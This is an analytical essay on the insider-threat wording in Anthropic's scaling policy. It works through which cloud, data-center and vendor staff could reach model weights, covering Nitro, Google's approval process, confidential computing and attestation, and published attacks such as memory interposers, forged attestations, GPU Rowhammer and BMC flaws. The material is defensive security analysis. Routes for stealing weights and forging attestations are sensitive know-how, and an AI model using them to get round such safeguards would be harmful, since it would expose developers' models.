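Habryka's reading fits version 2.2 best. The footnote explains the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion in the changelog by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". An appendix on the lower ASL-2 standard treats vendor and supplier security as a supply chain matter and puts the insider risk program under the heading "Workforce". Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner's safeguards differed. That requirement would achieve less if the partner's staff were automatically out of scope.

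The case for a broader reading is that Anthropic never defined "insider" and the footnote sorts insiders by access, not employer. Karnofsky's clarification fits the wording less well, because the footnote doesn't mention authorization. Under the text as written, an Anthropic engineer who maintains a server that runs Claude is a sophisticated insider even without permission to see the weights, but the clarification would exclude that engineer.

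Habryka also reported that he had asked between five and fifteen people, along with Claude and Gemini, and that they agreed with the narrow reading. The people were not a random sample, and a chatbot's opinion adds little because it can present an inference as the content of the text. Gemini's answer, for example, was that the footnote defines insiders "specifically as internal employees", which is a plausible inference but is not in the footnote. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would take his side.

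For support, Karnofsky cited the first authoritative-looking result of a web search for "insider risk", a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) titled *Defining Insider Threats*. It defines an insider as anyone who has or had "authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". The examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair persons who have a badge. CISA also describes "third-party threats", which typically come from contractors or vendors who are not formal members of an organization but have some access to its facilities, systems or networks for their work.

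This shows that insiders don't have to be employees, but it is less clear that a cloud company's technician is an insider at the company's customer. CISA's repair person enters the organization's building with a badge it issued, whereas Anthropic's weights go to Amazon's building and Amazon issues the badge. The technician is clearly an insider at Amazon. Whether they are also one at Anthropic depends on whether permission to service an Amazon server counts as authorized access to Anthropic's resources, and CISA's definition doesn't settle that.

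CISA's purpose is also nearly the opposite of the footnote's. CISA wants organizations to protect themselves against insiders, and its broad definition, which can cover someone who knows a company's prices and costs, makes them consider more people. Anthropic used the term for people it did not promise to stop, so defining it broadly there leaves more people out of the promise. The agency's updated guide warns that insiders with privileged access could alter a model's parameters, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). That is a reason to guard against such people, but it doesn't help decide whom Anthropic excluded.

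RAND's report on model weights is more directly relevant, and Anthropic named it in the policy as guidance to follow where appropriate. The report gives "company employees" as an example of insiders, which suggests that there are other kinds. But a commenter on Habryka's post searched the report and found that almost every passage on insider threats mentioned only employees. RAND's usage is therefore closer to Habryka's but doesn't rule out Karnofsky's.

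### What outsiders could not check

Clearer wording could have settled much of the dispute. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major cloud companies, a word other than "insider", or at least a clear definition. With any of these, readers would have known whether Anthropic was promising to stop a Google executive.

The remaining disagreements were about facts. Readers did not know how many people at each host could reach the machines, whether Anthropic had authorized any of them to access the weights, or whether the hosts' controls would stop a theft their own executives had ordered. Clinton was in a position to know much of this but spoke only in general terms. Karnofsky was more specific about partner staff but said he was giving an impression.

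Anthropic's own procedures gave outsiders little help. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected independent experts to check its threat model and test its defenses, but it planned to share the findings with management. It also promised a third-party review about once a year, which would cover whether the company had followed its procedures but not whether the results were good. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had the final say on unintentionally ambiguous passages, so Anthropic could decide for itself which reading it had to comply with.

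Anthropic said it would aim to clear up such ambiguities in the next update, and Karnofsky promised to push for a clarification or revision. The next update was version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, no longer contains the footnote or the list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams. It still uses the word "insiders" without defining it. Anthropic mentions contractors and AI systems as well as employees, but doesn't say whether a host's staff count as insiders.

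For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic now recommends that developers be able to show that theft of the weights would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This focus on likely harm is close to Karnofsky's view of the threat. If Google secretly copied Claude to improve Gemini, that might not breach the standard unless the copy leaked or Google used it to build and release something dangerous.

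The rewrite removed the sentence Habryka accused Anthropic of violating, but it did not define "insider". In the February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic again used access to systems as the criterion, rather than the authorized access Karnofsky had said he meant.

The new policy somewhat strengthens outside checks. Anthropic must show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. It must also bring in an external reviewer if a heavily redacted report covers models that have reached the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. The reviewer could see nearly everything in the report, but wouldn't learn how many cloud staff can reach the weights unless Anthropic had included that number.

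## What each outside job can reach, according to system designs and security reviews

On an ordinary cloud server, an engineer who controls the host can read a customer's weights. The hypervisor assigns memory to each virtual machine, so whoever controls it can read all of that memory, including the decrypted weights of a running model. *Security Model*, a guide by the AI developer Cohere to a service that hides customers' data from the server provider, states that the provider "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing prevents it. The engineer would only need to save a copy of the machine's memory, which is a standard way to diagnose a crash.

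### Site reliability engineers and host engineers

Amazon designed its servers to take this ability away from its own staff. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, splits each server into physically separate parts. Customers' virtual machines run on the main board, while small computers called Nitro Cards handle the network, the storage and the commands from Amazon's management systems, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. (AWS, or Amazon Web Services, is Amazon's cloud business.)

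AWS claims that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Even its most privileged operators can only send commands from a fixed list, and none of the commands returns customer data. The hypervisor has no networking software, so it can't send anything out by itself. It waits for instructions from a controller on one of the host's cards, and the controller also only answers requests. Neither opens an outgoing connection in normal operation, so an attempt to do so would set off an alarm, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*.

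Without administrative logins, AWS engineers sometimes can't investigate a subtle fault on the server where it happened, and have to reproduce it with the customer on special debugging hardware. Other hosts may have kept administrative logins for this reason.

Amazon has said that the claim also covers servers with AI accelerators, including those with its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types with GPUs (AWSInsider, 2024). If the claim is true, a site reliability engineer who maintains a Trainium server running Claude has logical access to the server but cannot read the weights.

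In late 2022, Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to check the design of its Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of NCC Group's report, assessed seven claims. AWS claimed that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that employees can't read encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic. It also claimed that every command requires authorization, that it logs every command, and that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

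Redford and Kuan found that the design fully supported all seven. An operator's permission applies only to particular machines and soon expires, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. Redford and Kuan thought a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

However, the review has large gaps. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's documents, did no hands-on testing, and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They did not evaluate the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards or physical security. None of the seven claims mentions accelerators. The review affirmed Nitro's security claims only for the design, although AWS (2026) wrote in conference slides that it had affirmed all of them. The review is good evidence that Amazon built no login for its operators, but much weaker evidence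 that an expert insider could not find another way in.

Amazon has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the software. In 2025, it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon has proved mathematically that the component keeps each virtual machine's data private while the machine starts, runs and shuts down. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. The component is available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, but Saidi doesn't say whether Amazon will bring it to all of its accelerator servers.

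Some Amazon engineers may also have routes to the weights that Nitro does not address. The seven claims cover a customer's rented server and its attached disks, but not the separate storage service that may hold the weight file or the key service that can decrypt it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), notes that even if operators can't enter a virtual machine, a cloud company typically has a control plane. This set of administrative tools can copy, shut down or reconfigure a service, including its security settings. NCC Group did not review Amazon's wider control plane.

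Access also depends on who the customer is. A developer can run its model on virtual machines it rents, or the cloud company can run the model as its own service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. If Amazon's Bedrock team operates the virtual machines that hold Claude, Nitro treats that team as the customer and doesn't lock it out of them. The developer would then depend on Amazon's rules for the Bedrock team.

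### Google's approvals and its TPUs

Google relies more on having colleagues approve engineers' access. Most of its staff can't open a shell (a command line with broad control) on the machines that run its services, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024. They work through tools that accept a fixed set of commands and require a second person's approval for risky ones, such as reading or deleting data. An engineer who needs more access can ask to join the role that runs a service, usually for less than a day. A colleague has to approve the request because members of the role can read, change or delete any data it owns.

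A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell if someone approves. If the usual controls would lock everyone out, one engineer can log in alone using keys that Google stores offline. Google records the whole session, which would help catch a thief but might not prevent the theft. Google Cloud doesn't say how many people could use those keys, and it says some services adopt its latest controls more slowly than others. Under these rules, a Google engineer who wanted to steal weights would usually need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves a request without checking it carefully.

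Google has gone further for at least one service, Private AI Compute, which runs AI models on data from people's phones. Google designed it so that even a rogue administrator with control of the hypervisors couldn't read the data. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of source code and configuration as well as architecture, which made the assessment more technical than the one of Nitro. The reviewers found some flaws but concluded that users would have strong protection from malicious insiders. Data could leak only through the TPU hardware, the key store or the central system that authorizes software. Google's procedures are meant to stop any single insider from compromising one of these, though Google as an organization still could.

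The service runs its models on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google says this platform, which starts with the sixth generation of TPUs, has protections comparable to those of ordinary confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes an eighth-generation system, TPU 8tx, "for secure and confidential inference". A developer such as Anthropic might therefore be able to rent TPUs whose administrators can't read the weights. But NCC Group assessed the privacy of phone users' data, not the secrecy of weights, and its findings don't show how Google runs the TPUs that serve Claude.

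There is less evidence about Microsoft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list its Azure Confidential VMs alongside Amazon's and Google's products, and write that all three provide some of the guarantees a developer needs. They don't describe how Microsoft limits its own engineers' access, and their only example of restricted operator access is Amazon's Nitro. Unless a developer knows it is using a confidential virtual machine or a comparable design, it should assume that some of the host's engineers can read the memory. The same applies at smaller hosts such as Nscale and TensorWave, which aren't covered by the protections of Nitro or Google's internal approvals.

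### Data-center technicians

Data-center technicians may have no account on the servers they repair. Their access depends mainly on how close they get to a server and whether it is running.

Entering a data center does not by itself give someone access to the weights. AWS staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach the server rooms, and escorts accompany all visitors, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. AWS admits both employees and contractors if they have a business need. ServeTheHome reported that Google restricts each data-center floor to technicians and engineers who need to be there, so many people who work in the building never see a server. Few Google employees get in at all, judging by the title of Wong (2020), *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, although one percent of the workforce was still more than a thousand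 people. Google Cloud also keeps some servers in other companies' data centers, where the building staff may work for someone else.

A guard or electrician who can enter the building but can't open the racks could cut the power or let someone in. To get the weights, they would need help from a person who can open the equipment or log in to it.

The next barrier is the cabinet around the servers. Once someone has opened it, only digital protections such as passwords remain, according to Data Center Knowledge. Many conventional data centers have no barrier between the racks and the people on the floor, who could plug a USB stick with malicious software into a server. Google removes or disables unnecessary ports, locks the others in firmware, and encloses some of its racks, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (May 2024). But a faulty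 cabinet lock can delay an urgent repair.

Replacing a part brings a technician close to decrypted weights, but the weights disappear from memory if the server has to be shut down for the repair. Each accelerator also holds only part of a large model. For example, a two-terabyte model would need at least ten accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, so a technician who could read one accelerator's memory would get at most a tenth of the weights.

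A technician trying to steal a model would probably do better to add a device that records traffic inside the server than to remove hardware. Google uses attestation to reject unauthorized devices where the hardware supports it. Its systems also check for suspicious combinations of events, such as a rack-door alarm followed by a signal that someone has opened the server's case. They can then stop the software, wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network.

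Google Cloud claims that these defenses prevent an attacker who gets to a machine from extracting any data. I know of no reason to treat this as more than a design goal.

NCC Group excluded physical security from its Nitro review, so there is less public evidence about technicians than about engineers who log in remotely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat physical attacks as a risk even for servers with confidential computing. One example is a cold boot attack, in which someone reads a memory chip just after the power goes off, before its contents fade.

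Retired disks are easier to protect. AWS erases or destroys disks that held customer data before they leave its control, using methods from NIST 800-88, a US government guideline. Encryption at rest protects a disk that goes missing before then, but destruction still matters because a thief could keep an encrypted disk for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Encryption also only helps if customers use it, and Redford and Kuan note that AWS still offers unencrypted storage volumes.

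### Chip designers, firmware signers and repair staff

An accelerator's designers can affect every copy of it, years before anyone trains the models it will run. Anderson and colleagues point out that the hardware has to work on unencrypted data, so the people who design and build it can always add a hidden channel that leaks that data.

Google's TPU hardware has been described as designed and built by Google, but outside companies also work on it. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Broadcom designed the eighth-generation training chip and MediaTek designed the inference chip, both for TSMC to manufacture. Trusting Google's hardware therefore partly means trusting these companies' staff. A designer acting alone would have to get a malicious change past colleagues and testing, and would still need a way to send the stolen data out of a data center that someone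 else runs.

A firmware signer may have an easier task. The signer uses the vendor's private key to sign each new firmware version, and the host installs it on its servers, often thousands of them. If a signed version contains malicious code, every chip that receives it will run that code, even if the signer has never touched a server.

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 servers, a technician who could tamper with ten a day would need 1,000 working days to reach them all, while one firmware update could reach them in a single rollout. Whoever signs that update therefore doesn't need to know which servers hold the model. Reaching more servers doesn't make the theft more valuable, though, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

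But the signer usually depends on other people. The vendor may require several people to review the code and authorize the signature, and someone at the host has to approve the update. The host's staff may help without knowing it, because installing a vendor's signed updates is a normal part of their job. The malicious firmware also has to get the weights out through the host's network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could also alter the code in the vendor's own systems before anyone signs it, or tamper with hardware on its way to the data center.

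Vendor engineers who service machines remotely have only the access that the hosting company gives them. An account on a server's management controller, a small computer that works even when the main processor is off, might let them restart the server or change its firmware. An administrator account on the server itself could let them read its memory, as it could for the hosting company's own engineers. Amazon says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, which would include vendor engineers.

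Staff who receive failed parts are the least likely of the vendor's employees to get any weights. An accelerator's main memory is empty by the time the accelerator arrives. A failed disk could still hold data, but AWS's rules require AWS to securely erase it before returning it to the manufacturer, or to destroy it if it is too broken to erase. The risk is greater at a host that returns unencrypted disks under warranty.

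### How confidential computing and attestation work

The protected part of the hardware in confidential computing is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Not even the operating system or the hypervisor can read its memory, and the hardware turns off debugging tools inside it. Attestation lets the hardware prove to a distant computer which program the enclave is running. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the weights reach the enclave as follows:

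1. The developer and the cloud company agree on a program that will load and run the model. They compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, *k*, and then encrypts *k* with a second key held in a key management system. The host can store the encrypted weights and the encrypted *k* without being able to read either.
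3. The host starts the program in an enclave, and the hardware computes the fingerprint of what is actually running.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
5. The program sends this document and the encrypted *k* to the key management system, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
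6. If they match, the key management system decrypts *k*, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
7. The program recovers *k* with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

The host carries all these messages but cannot read *k*, because the private key stays in the enclave. If a site reliability engineer replaces the program with one that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key management system will not send *k*.

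The protection also has to extend to the accelerator, where most of the computation happens. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have confidential computing built in, so the weights can stay encrypted until they are inside the chip. Otherwise the host can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight". Their paper also doesn't cover the connections between accelerators, which is a significant omission because frontier models usually need many accelerators at once.

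Large customers can already get some of this from a cloud company. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to run part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers. Private Cloud Compute is a system for processing iPhone users' AI requests privately.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

With confidential computing, a developer has to trust fewer of the host's staff but more of the people who make the hardware and control the keys. Anyone who steals the key that signs attestation documents could make a malicious program look like the approved one. A flaw in the accelerator's firmware could expose memory that is supposed to be private. On a processor from AMD or Intel, these risks come largely from the chip company. AWS describes Nitro as "always on" confidential computing. Amazon makes both the hypervisor and much of the hardware that enforces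 this protection, so a developer using Nitro still has to trust the Amazon engineers who design the system, even if it doesn't have to trust the ones who operate it.

The location of the key management system can matter as much as the chip. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the company then essentially has access to the keys and could bypass the rules on who may use them. The developer could instead run the key system on its own machines, but it would then have to build and defend that system. The third option is to generate the keys inside the enclave and never let them out. This is difficult to engineer, but RAND in effect requires it for SL4 and SL5.

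The developer's own staff also remain a risk. Someone who can change the key management system's rules can approve a different program and give it the weights. Someone who can tamper with the computer that builds the approved program could also expose the weights, as could someone who leaves an old version approved after researchers have found a flaw in it. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that a developer can use attestation to shut out its own operators too, so confidential computing could reduce the number of both insiders and outside staff with effective access.

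Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask cloud companies to guarantee that the hardware isolates the enclave, that its signing keys stay secret, and that it measures and reports the running program correctly. They treat limits on the company's operators as useful but optional. This makes sense because their threat model assumes that the attacker already controls everything outside the enclave, so an operator's login shouldn't matter if the enclave works.

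They also recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code and build the program themselves. If two independent builds are identical, neither company can have secretly added code. For SL4 and SL5, they report that RAND wants protection against physical attacks and an audit showing that the program doesn't leak the weights.

The paper describes a design, and Anthropic doesn't claim in it that Claude runs this way. The design covers only the period when a model is answering requests, so an unencrypted backup or a copy left over from training would give outside staff a way around it.

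### RAND's secure data centers

A developer could also design a data center that needs fewer people. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that a specialized SL5 facility for running trained models could be built now with proven technology.

RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. It has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, arrived at a similar design in their presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* by removing every process and feature the facility could do without. They chose minimal on-site staff, tight limits on what anyone may bring in, and no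 networking, and accepted that the system would be available only intermittently. They saw limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

These choices would affect nearly every outside job. With no remote connection, a site reliability engineer couldn't log in from another city. With fixed software, a firmware signer couldn't send a malicious update after installation, although the original firmware could already be malicious. Fewer technicians would enter, and those who did would find it harder to bring in a recording device. Chip designers would be the hardest to remove, but the diodes and restricted connections should make it harder to send anything out through a hidden channel.

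Such a facility would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that needs constant connections and frequent updates. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For now, most frontier models will probably stay in data centers where people do the jobs described below.

### Access by job

Unless otherwise stated, the table describes a host that encrypts its disks but doesn't use confidential computing. "Help" includes help given unknowingly.

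| Job | Kind of access | Help needed to obtain usable weights | Control that would remove the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host engineer with full control of an ordinary server | Logical | None, unless the host requires approval | Confidential computing, or a host with no operator login |
| Google engineer with approved shell access | Logical | An approver, except in a lockout | Confidential computing or a hardened TPU platform |
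| Operator of an Amazon Nitro host | Logical, through a fixed list of commands | Someone who can change Nitro's software, or an unknown flaw | Already removed, if Nitro works as designed |
| Engineer who writes the hypervisor | Logical, through code | Reviewers and the staff or systems that install the code | Confidential computing that doesn't rely on the hypervisor |
| Engineer on the cloud company's key service | Logical access to keys | Someone who can copy the encrypted weights | Keys that stay with the developer or inside an enclave |
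| Guard or electrician | Physical access to the building | Someone who can open or log in to a server | Locked racks and escorts |
| Technician who opens a running server | Physical | Possibly an expert who can supply a recording device | Confidential computing with strong physical protection, or automatic wiping |
| Technician or contractor who handles retired disks | Physical | Someone with the decryption key | Erasure or destruction before the disk leaves the host's control |
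| Chip designer | Indirect, through the hardware | Design reviewers, and a way to send data out of the host's network | No complete remedy; independent inspection and restricted outgoing connections reduce the risk |
| Firmware signer | Indirect, through signed code | The host's staff who install the update, and a way to send data out | Independent code review, several required signers and fixed firmware |
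| Vendor engineer who services machines remotely | Logical, through an account from the host | Someone at the host who grants the account | No remote vendor accounts |
| Vendor employee who receives failed parts | Physical access to the part | Someone who sends a disk without erasing it, plus the key if it is encrypted | Erasure or destruction before return |

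## What laboratory attacks show about physical and firmware access

Confidential computing is supposed to keep the weights secret even from the people who run the server. In 2025, two university teams showed that someone who can open an Intel or AMD server can break this protection with cheap equipment.

### Attacks on server memory

Both teams used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, which should hide it from anyone recording the traffic, but current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt deterministically. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes. An attacker can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is. An older Intel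 design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write that the newer designs use weaker encryption so that they can protect up to a terabyte.

A team led by the Belgian university KU Leuven built the interposer for its Battering RAM attack for less than €50. The device makes several memory addresses lead to the same place, which breaks the separation between protected and unprotected data. KU Leuven reported that the team extracted sensitive information and needed only limited physical access to the motherboard. The software fixes that Intel and AMD had released for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, did not stop Battering RAM.

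Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, an attack whose interposer only records data. They used less than $1,000 in secondhand electronics to extract an attestation key from an Intel server, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that someone with this key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without the protection of SGX, one of Intel's confidential computing technologies. Among Intel servers, WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on third-generation Xeon models, which use DDR4, an older type of memory.

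The Georgia Tech and Purdue team then extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory in TEE.fail (Chuang et al.), made public in October 2025. They again spent less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They took a key from a fully updated fifth-generation Intel Xeon machine, which Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted, and the key let them forge attestations on any computer. They also recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server, even though AMD had added a feature to block earlier attacks of this kind.

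Chuang and colleagues write that hobbyists could do this with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That seems true of building the device, but the first successful attack took specialists, who had to work out how Intel spreads data across the memory modules. They also modified the server's operating system. AMD similarly describes the attacker in the KU Leuven team's report as "privileged" and as having physical access. A data-center technician with no account on the server would have the physical access these attacks require, but not the privileged access to its software.

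### What Intel and AMD promise

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes that the attacks work. Intel repeated in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. It had also declined to fix the problem the KU Leuven team reported, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

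AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it has excluded. In December 2025, it released updates against a different attack that also needed physical access and targeted the security processor inside its server chips (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them "defense-in-depth" measures). TEE.fail is harder to fix because the encryption is built into the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption in its existing processors with an update.

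The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have moved toward confidential computing that barely slows the machine, even when this means weaker physical protection. The cloud company then has to supply the physical protection. An AI developer that adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company's staff therefore still depends on that company for physical security.

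### What researchers have shown for Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia promises somewhat more than Intel and AMD. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "protection against basic physical attacks" as a goal, with interposers on memory as an example, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia relies on the processor's maker to protect data in the server's main memory, however, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop an interposer there. Nvidia published this version of the paper in August 2025, about two months before TEE.fail demonstrated an interposer attack on DDR5 memory.

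Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel attestation and then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation check while running with no hardware protection. A customer would have believed the data was inside an enclave when the operator could read it. They did not report reading anything out of an Nvidia GPU.

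The same trick could expose model weights. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key management system that accepted a forged attestation would send the decryption key to an unprotected program, and the operator could then decrypt the whole weights file. Chuang and colleagues did not test such a system.

The GPU would be harder to attack than main memory. It encrypts its traffic with the processor differently for each message, so repeated data looks different each time. In Nvidia's large AI accelerators, the memory also sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer.

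Data crosses the links between GPUs unencrypted in the eight-GPU confidential mode of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that a physical attack could expose this data. It added that an attacker would need hard-to-find equipment, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. Once a model is running, the links tend to carry more intermediate results than weights. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links for up to eight GPUs, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims the same for all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack.

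In 2026, researchers looking for unprotected data on the path between processor and GPU found that Nvidia encrypts the bulk data but leaves some of the bookkeeping information around it readable (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). They still called Nvidia's system a major step forward, but found it hard to analyze because so many of its components are proprietary.

### Attacks without opening the server

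Some recent attacks need no physical access, so they are more relevant to host engineers than to technicians. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which derive their attestation keys from it. A host engineer with enough control over such a server might therefore be able to forge attestations without a technician's help.

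Fabricked, another attack on AMD processors, uses the UEFI, the firmware that starts a server before its operating system loads. Malicious UEFI firmware can leave part of the processor's memory routing unlocked, and a cloud company could then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestations, Tom's Hardware reported. AMD says it protects against malicious UEFI firmware, unlike interposers. Its threat model treats the UEFI as untrusted because the cloud company controls it.

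*GPUBreach* (2026) describes the attack closest to a theft of weights. It uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits change. The attacker only has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. In the main test, on a desktop or workstation GPU, the researchers recovered an encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. In a test described in an appendix, they also leaked model weights from an inference server, a machine that answers requests to a language model.

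The key was hard to catch because it stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model is running, so a thief has time to copy them. But the attack is less threatening to a frontier developer that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers. The researchers' GPU also had only about 47 gigabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model would fill more than 40 such GPUs.

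### Flaws in server-management software

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that technicians who log in to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) get "full system access to everything in the node". They also say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the BMC from customers' data and let it read little more than the card's health.

Many server makers use MegaRAC, a BMC software package from the firmware company AMI. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let a remote attacker get past MegaRAC's login and take full control. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, among others. AMI released a patch on March 11, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Hosts still had to wait for each server maker to adopt the patch and then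 take machines offline to install it.

On June 25, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2024-54085*). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Neither source identifies the attackers or victims, or connects the flaw to stolen model weights. But the listing is evidence of attacks on real systems, which the memory studies don't provide.

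Researchers found many similar flaws in 2026. In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in BMCs from companies including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. It also found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The next month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described a critical login bypass in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-center BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits.

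UEFI firmware, like BMCs, can be a source of such problems. In October 2026, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported that an exploit for a UEFI flaw was already circulating and targeted servers and data centers.

### What the flaws imply about vendor staff

None of this shows that employees of AMI or any other vendor have stolen data or can log in to their customers' servers. The AMI flaw looks like a mistake, and outsiders could exploit it as well as AMI's staff could. But an AMI engineer who deliberately slipped a similar flaw past the company's reviewers would have a potential way into servers at many hosts. The engineer would also need a connection to each host's management network, which a careful host keeps separate from the internet.

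Vendor staff can also learn about flaws before customers can fix them. While AMI was preparing its patch, some of its employees presumably knew of an unpatched way into hosts' servers.

Vendor engineers are a more meaningful group to count as having access to the weights than everyone who could exploit an unpatched flaw. They can change the code that hosts will install, and somebody could in principle list their names. Counting everyone who could exploit a flaw would be useless, because the total would include every competent hacker who could reach the server.

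Counting only authorized signers can miss people who are able to install malicious firmware, because signature checks can have flaws. A signature check is supposed to ensure that a server accepts firmware only from its vendor. In January 2025, a flaw that let attackers bypass this check on Supermicro's BMCs became public. The security company Binarly then got around the fix (Ivanov 2026, *Have you patched?*). On a server with such a flaw, a host administrator might be able to install malicious firmware without the vendor's help.

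A count of current permissions can also miss people. In June 2026, Supermicro disclosed a BMC flaw that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had found. An attacker needs administrator privileges to use it, but Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* warns of "permanent compromise of the controller", so an administrator with a few hours of approved access might be able to keep control after the approval expires.

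### From the laboratory to a guarded data center

None of these researchers extracted a frontier model's weights or tested Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Amazon's Nitro servers, so there is no direct evidence about some of the machines that matter most for Claude. The AMI flaw is probably more relevant to smaller hosts that buy standard servers than to Amazon and Google, which design much of their own equipment.

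*TEE Anchor* points out that interposers have to be installed on the machine, so servers in a cloud company's guarded data centers are better protected. This is a good argument about intruders, but it is weaker for technicians because the guards let them in. A technician would still have to install the device without anyone noticing the interruption or the extra hardware, and then come back for the recording or find a way to send it out. The researchers, by contrast, had as much time as they wanted and no colleagues watching them.

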